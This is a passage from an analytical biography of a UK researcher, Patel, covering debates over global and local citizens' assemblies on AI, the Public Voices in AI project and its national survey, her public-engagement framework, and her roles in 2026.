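The first, which is hard to dispute, is that AI affects people everywhere, but few of them have any say in how the world governs it. In *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, Davies and Colom (2025) point to underpaid workers who help build AI systems and residents of drought-stricken areas that host data centres.

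A second premise is that these people have something to contribute that experts lack. Davies and Colom argue that governing AI requires understanding how people experience and respond to it, which technical research doesn't provide. In 2016, Patel had said much the same about economics. The argument works well for questions such as whether a hospital should let AI make decisions about patients, but less well for whether a safety test would detect a dangerous model.

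Third, ordinary people from many countries must be able to deliberate together on a technical subject. The food assembly is evidence that they can, since its members worked across languages and time zones and produced at least some specific proposals. It doesn't show that the proposals were good, and food may be an easier subject than AI because everyone has experience of it.

The last premise is that some international body will take notice. The UN has created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, and an independent scientific panel to inform it. The two are modelled on the annual climate conference and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Davies and Colom want the scientific panel to cover public attitudes to AI, and the Dialogue to have a permanent way of hearing from citizens.

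Even if all four premises are true, a single global assembly may not be the best method. Davies and Colom cite a 2024 report on five ways to involve citizens across the world. These include local discussions that feed into global meetings, and citizen rapporteurs who sit in the meetings.

### The case for starting locally

In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) reject the fourth premise. Stefaan Verhulst co-founded the GovLab and The Data Tank, two research organisations that work on data and governance, and Claudia Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies. They wrote before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, so they were answering earlier proposals for a global assembly rather than Patel and Wilson's article.

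Their central objection is that no public authority "with teeth" exists at the global level. International bodies can publish principles but can't make anyone follow them. Verhulst and Chwalisz add that global assemblies tend to produce recommendations too broad to implement. Their example is the first climate assembly's declaration, which consisted of seven one-sentence statements. One said that all governments and people must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. They find it hard to identify any concrete impact beyond the participants' own experience.

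Verhulst and Chwalisz argue that local and regional assemblies would do better because people know how AI affects their own schools, hospitals and transport, and more easily trust a process they can see. Local engagement can also give an AI system a "social licence", meaning the informal consent of the community where it operates. A local assembly can also work with a public body that can act on its advice. For example, they suggest that a university could ask an assembly to help write its policy on students' use of generative AI. They also propose assemblies for the European Union, which can make and enforce law on AI.

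The objection about vagueness has weakened since they wrote. A demand that three-quarters of farm subsidies reward sustainable practice is specific enough for a government to adopt or refuse. The objection about enforcement still stands, because national governments and the EU decide on subsidies, and the assembly has no authority over them.

But local assemblies may also lack binding power. Greater Manchester residents took part in both the Economic Council and the Biometrics Council, and no authority had to follow either council's advice. Working locally makes it easier to find someone who could act on a recommendation, but doesn't oblige them to. Local decisions also have limited reach. A city can refuse to buy an AI system for its hospitals, but it has little control over how a company on another continent trains the underlying model.

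Verhulst and Chwalisz accept the need for both local and global deliberation, and describe their position as "not a rejection of globalism". But they would put scarce money and political effort into local and regional assemblies first, and let global governance learn from them. Supporters of a global assembly disagree with this order because they think that decisions about AI are already under way internationally, and that citizens will miss the chance to influence them if they wait. This argument seems right for the most powerful AI models, which a few companies develop for the whole world, while the local approach is stronger for the many decisions about how to use those models.

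In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, offer a different reply to the problem of enforcement. They compare the race to build advanced AI to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but any hunter who doubts the others will leave to catch a hare alone. Landemore and Tang argue that AI companies and governments would likewise gain more from a shared slowdown than from racing, but don't trust their rivals to slow down too.

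If this is correct, the parties need assurance more than coercion. Independent evaluators could check whether companies keep to an agreed pace, but Landemore and Tang doubt that a rival government would trust evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds. They propose a citizens' assembly that is independent of companies and governments. This would make the lack of a world authority less important, but the argument depends on the comparison. A government that values winning the race more than a shared slowdown has a reason to defect even when it trusts everyone else. It is also uncertain whether Washington or Beijing would trust randomly selected citizens any more than it would trust the evaluators.

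### The proposal for a citizens' track

The most developed plan combines the two levels. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) proposes that communities around the world hold their own assemblies on AI, that international bodies create "docking points" where officials could hear, consider and engage with the results, and that deliberation across borders receive funding. The proposal came out on 6 July 2026, as the UN's Global Dialogue opened. Its four authors, who include Wilson but not Patel, come from Connected by Data (a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the University of Sheffield and Iswe.

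A case book published alongside it covers more than 80 participatory projects on AI from the previous five years. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), these involved over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries. This is strong evidence that people will take part in such projects, though it is hard to judge their influence from the number who took part.

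The docking points would partly answer Verhulst and Chwalisz, because they would connect local assemblies to the international bodies that discuss AI. But a space to consider advice wouldn't oblige anyone to follow it or let the UN enforce anything. The plan also depends on the leaders of those bodies agreeing to create the docking points.

In September 2026 the track was still a campaign, with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat. The Citizens' Track on AI website listed The Data Tank, Verhulst's organisation, among its supporters, which suggests the two camps can work together on a plan with a large local element. The organisers were holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies, and hoped to connect the track to the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027.

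## Public voices in AI and her present roles

When Patel and Wilson made their case for a global assembly on AI, Patel was finishing a project on how researchers, companies and officials in Britain could involve the public in more everyday decisions about developing AI, using it and making policy on it. She took part through her own company and a university research network.

Companies House's *Company Overview for ELGON SOCIAL RESEARCH LIMITED* gives the company's date of incorporation as 1 February 2022, the month after she moved to Ipsos. Its registered business is social science and market research.

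Patel is the policy and public engagement lead of the Digital Good Network, which is based at the University of Sheffield and studies what good digital technology would look like. Its premise is that researchers have paid more attention to the harms of digital technology. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the UK's public funder of social science, gave it £4 million. It runs from 2022 to 2027, according to Birmingham Museums Trust's *Digital Good Network*. Helen Kennedy, a professor of digital society at Sheffield, directs it, and the sociologist Ros Williams is associate director. According to the University of Sheffield's *New £4 million Digital Good Network aims to ensure technologies are beneficial*, they planned to distribute about half the money through research grants, internships, fellowships and training.

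### Public Voices in AI

Public Voices in AI ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The Digital Good Network coordinated it, and the project's partners were Elgon Social, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and University College London. Responsible AI UK, a national research programme, funded it. The University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI* also credits BRAID, a responsible AI programme of the arts and humanities research council.

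The project combined an evidence review, a national survey, research with communities, and guidance for people who work on AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public voices in AI* describes how its staff worked with community researchers in Belfast, Southampton and the London borough of Lambeth, who asked people what a good society would look like before asking what AI might do for it. A separate fund paid for projects led by community organisations. Patel's main individual contribution was the guidance described below, and colleagues led the evidence review and the survey.

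Susan Oman, a Sheffield researcher on data and inequality, carried out the review with Sara Cannizzaro. They examined 320 pieces of evidence on what people think of AI and recorded who had done the research and why. Oman reports in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* that researchers who are positive about AI tend to find that the public is positive too, while critics tend to find that the public is worried. The pattern held for AI in general and for particular uses such as facial recognition.

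Oman also criticises "inclusion washing", in which researchers target a group to suggest that it approves. Her example is a finding that Black women support AI in breast cancer diagnosis. The researchers had approached only Black women and worded the questions in a way that made the claim easy to produce.

Her warning also applies to Public Voices in AI. Its members believed in public involvement from the start, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had already called for tighter rules on biometrics, so the design of their survey is important.

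### What 3,513 people thought

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the survey in October and November 2024. They invited 5,650 members of a panel that NatCen had recruited at random, and 62% replied. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 222 people answered by telephone, mostly because they don't use the internet or preferred not to answer online.

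The researchers included extra people from groups that surveys often miss, then weighted the results to match the UK population. The sample had 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with low digital skills, 433 Asian people and 198 Black people. The researchers had wanted at least 380 Black respondents, but even the most suitable of nine survey providers had only 353 Black members on its whole panel.

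They asked about eight uses of AI, and put the questions about benefit and concern separately so that people could express both. The results for four of the uses were:

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Were concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |
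| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |

An average across all uses would hide most of this variation. National figures also hide differences between groups. For example, 57% of Black respondents were concerned about police facial recognition.

Concern about the use of AI in welfare had risen from 44% in the previous survey, in 2022–23. The comparison is only approximate, because that survey left out Northern Ireland and had a different mix of respondents. As in the 2019 survey on facial recognition, many respondents were judging a technology they knew little about.

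Half of respondents felt that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values. Seventy-two per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62%, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. These are large majorities from a good sample, but the question about comfort didn't require people to weigh regulation against any drawback, such as a longer wait for a useful medical tool.

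The two institutes drew slightly different lessons for policy. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), Octavia Field Reid, an associate director at the institute, criticised the government's "current inaction" on legislation. Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor who directed the Turing's public policy programme, stressed the government's promise to give regulators more money and expertise.

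### The six advisers

The project also had a People's Advisory Panel of six members of the public, which Connected by Data ran. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* describes six online meetings between July 2024 and February 2025. Members discussed which uses of AI the survey should cover, which communities the planned research would miss, and who needed to hear the results. In November they also commented on early designs from the government's new digital centre, which works to modernise public services.

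Oman credits the panel with the decision to publish the review's findings as a webtoon, a comic designed for phones, which is a real but modest influence. All six members had taken part in public engagement on AI before, for example in a panel held alongside the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. They could therefore give useful advice quickly, but they were unusually interested in the subject, and six people can't represent the country.

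The panel's own article, Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts*, came out before the government's 2025 spending review. The panel wanted a national programme to teach people about AI, and worried that schools were adopting technology without enough thought about its effect on young learners. Some members had become more optimistic about AI during the year and others more concerned. The panel also wanted people to be free not to take part.

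### Patel's framework and workbook

Patel's *A Framework and Self Assessment Workbook for Including Public Voices in AI* (2025) is for organisations deciding how to involve the public. According to RAi UK's *Public Voices in AI*, the workbook covers ways to engage people at different stages of work on AI, on a range from "low power" to "high power". The project as a whole covered research, development, deployment and policy. Patel based the range on Arnstein's ladder and the IAP2 spectrum, as she had done for the five levels in *Participatory data stewardship*.

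Adding the stages improves on the 2021 framework, because the same people can have a lot of power over one decision and none over another. An organisation has to ask which decisions are still open at each stage, who will be affected by them, and how much say those people have.

Suppose a council wants to buy an AI tool that picks out benefit claims for extra checks. The supplier tests it on 10,000 old claims. The tool flags 1,000, of which 700 contain errors and 300 are correct. If the council used the tool, people with correct claims like those 300 would wait longer for their money.

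At the research stage, before the council decides it needs a tool, it could ask claimants what goes wrong now. They might say most mistakes come from a confusing form, which the council could fix without AI. Claimants would have the least power if the council read their answers and decided for itself, and the most if they shared the decision on whether to buy anything.

By the **development** stage, the supplier has probably built most of the tool, but the council can still set conditions in the contract. Claimants might want the supplier to report errors separately for disabled people. They could also help choose how readily the tool flags a claim. Suppose a stricter setting would flag only 400 claims, of which 60 were correct. Fewer people would wait unfairly, but the council would catch 340 claims with errors instead of 700. An engineer can calculate these numbers but has no special authority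 to say which result is fairer. Other residents also have a stake in this choice, because they pay for the mistakes the council misses.

**Deployment** begins when the council switches the tool on. A letter telling claimants about it would give them almost no power, but a panel of claimants that saw the error figures every three months and could suspend the tool would have a lot.

Finally, the council could involve residents in its general **policy** on AI, such as a rule that only a member of staff may refuse a claim. Residents might also ask for a simple way to appeal. In the national survey, 65% of people said appeal procedures would make them more comfortable with AI.

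The example also shows a weakness of self-assessment. The council could let claimants write the whole letter and give itself a high mark for deployment, even though claimants had no say in whether to buy the tool. A fair assessment would give more weight to the most important decisions, and someone outside the council should check it.

### When developers can ignore the public

The council in this example can make claimants' advice a condition of the contract, which the supplier has to meet to make the sale. A company that develops a general-purpose model for millions of customers faces no such pressure from one council, and can carry on as before whether or not it fills in the workbook.

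The survey report credits Patel's framework with the idea of an "AI-cracy", in which a small, privileged group controls how AI develops, to everyone else's detriment. The project's intended audience included researchers, developers and policymakers "not yet committed to responsible AI". In *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*, Oman and Cannizzaro hoped that policy documents and industry codes of practice would cite more evidence of public views.

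Field Reid argues that developers have reason to listen to the public because ignoring it could provoke a backlash and slow the adoption of AI. This is plausible for a product that people can refuse, such as a chatbot. The argument is weaker for the benefits tool, because claimants can't take their claim to another council and few people know that such tools exist.

Oman and Cannizzaro also cite Article 4 of the EU's AI Act. From February 2025, it required organisations that provide or use AI to make sure their staff understood it, taking into account the people they would use it on. They argue that this understanding should include what different groups of the public think. But staff can learn what people think without acting on it, and the Act doesn't cover a British council that uses AI only in Britain.

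Guidance can at least help companies that are willing to listen. *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with technology companies, recommends that developers agree on the purpose of an engagement before recruiting participants, and check whether they feel pressure to give only positive feedback. But most of the survey's respondents didn't want to rely on companies' goodwill, and thought the government or regulators should have safety powers.

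### Where the work went next

The team presented its findings around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, in Parliament on 26 March and in Sheffield two days later. It also hoped to work with the Cabinet Office and the Welsh Government. In June the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) published the community research, which reports low public confidence in the direction of AI policy and participants' suggestions for how AI could serve the public. In July Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) published a report for NatCen on how people's politics shape their attitudes to AI.

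Some people who already work on participation have taken up Patel's framework. People Powered's *Resources for further reading* recommends it, along with a webinar on fair AI in public services that she gave for the UK Evaluation Society. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *A Framework and Self Assessment Workbook, Public Voices in AI* marks it as inactive, which may only mean that the project behind it has ended. Neither source names an organisation that changed an AI system after using the workbook.

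The citizens' track proposal of July 2026 is probably the most important continuation of Public Voices in AI. Three of the four organisations behind it, Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the University of Sheffield, had worked on the project.

### Living Well with Data

In 2026 Patel returned to data governance, the subject of much of her work at the Ada Lovelace Institute. In *Living well with data*, she argues that "mental models", or unconscious beliefs about the world, shape which problems people notice and which solutions they consider possible. She identifies ten models of data governance: data colonialism, ownership, control, technocracy, liberation, protection, justice, sovereignty, culture and stewardship.

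The choice of model affects which questions people ask about the council's benefit records. Someone who thinks of data as property will ask who owns a record and may sell it. Someone who thinks about data protection will ask whether the council has a lawful reason to use it. Someone concerned with data justice might mainly ask whether the tool's mistakes fall mostly on disabled people. The council could have a lawful reason to use the records even if they do.

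Patel argues that current ways of thinking about data are failing, citing public distrust, poor and biased datasets, and repeated failures of governance. She proposes stewardship instead, described in the report's subtitle as "a just and viable paradigm".

There is a good case for preferring stewardship to ownership. A benefit claim may contain details about the claimant's partner and children, so it is hard to say who owns the data, but a steward can look after the interests of the whole family. Stewardship works less well as a replacement for data protection, because people still need legal rights against a steward who does the job badly.

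It is also unclear how far mistaken beliefs explain the failures Patel describes. Some companies misuse data because it is profitable and regulators are weak. Their managers might understand stewardship and still see no reason to practise it. Patel calls understanding these models an "essential first step", which leaves room for stronger laws and different incentives as later steps.

### Her roles in 2026

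Patel's biographies list different current posts, partly because organisations rarely update the biographies. The table shows when each role last appeared.

| Role | Source | Last listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founder and chief executive of Elgon Social | Tech Policy Press biography | August 2026 |
| Researcher at the Digital Good Network | Tech Policy Press biography | August 2026 |
| Adviser to the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, on its equity framework | Tech Policy Press biography | August 2026 |
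| Senior fellow of the Finance Innovation Lab, a charity that works on reforming finance | CSaP | August 2026 |
| Stakeholder panel member for INSPIRE, an EU-funded project on inclusion in participation | People Powered profile | July 2026 |
| Affiliate of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy | Minderoo Centre profile | November 2026 |

The Minderoo Centre's listing is the most recent, but its text dates from May 2024 or earlier and still describes the COP26 partnership as current, so it is more reliable for her affiliation than for other details. It also lists her as a co-investigator of the Digital Good Network, one of the researchers who share responsibility for the grant.

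CSaP gives her title as "Policy Lead at Economic & Social Research Council". This almost certainly refers to her post at the Digital Good Network, which the council funds, rather than a job at the council itself.

In December 2025, *Meet The Foundry*, Acumen Academy's directory for the leadership programme where she was a fellow in 2021, listed her as research director at the Iswe Foundation. This is further evidence that she had a senior role in preparing the Global Citizens' Assembly, although none of the biographies from later in 2026 mentions the title.
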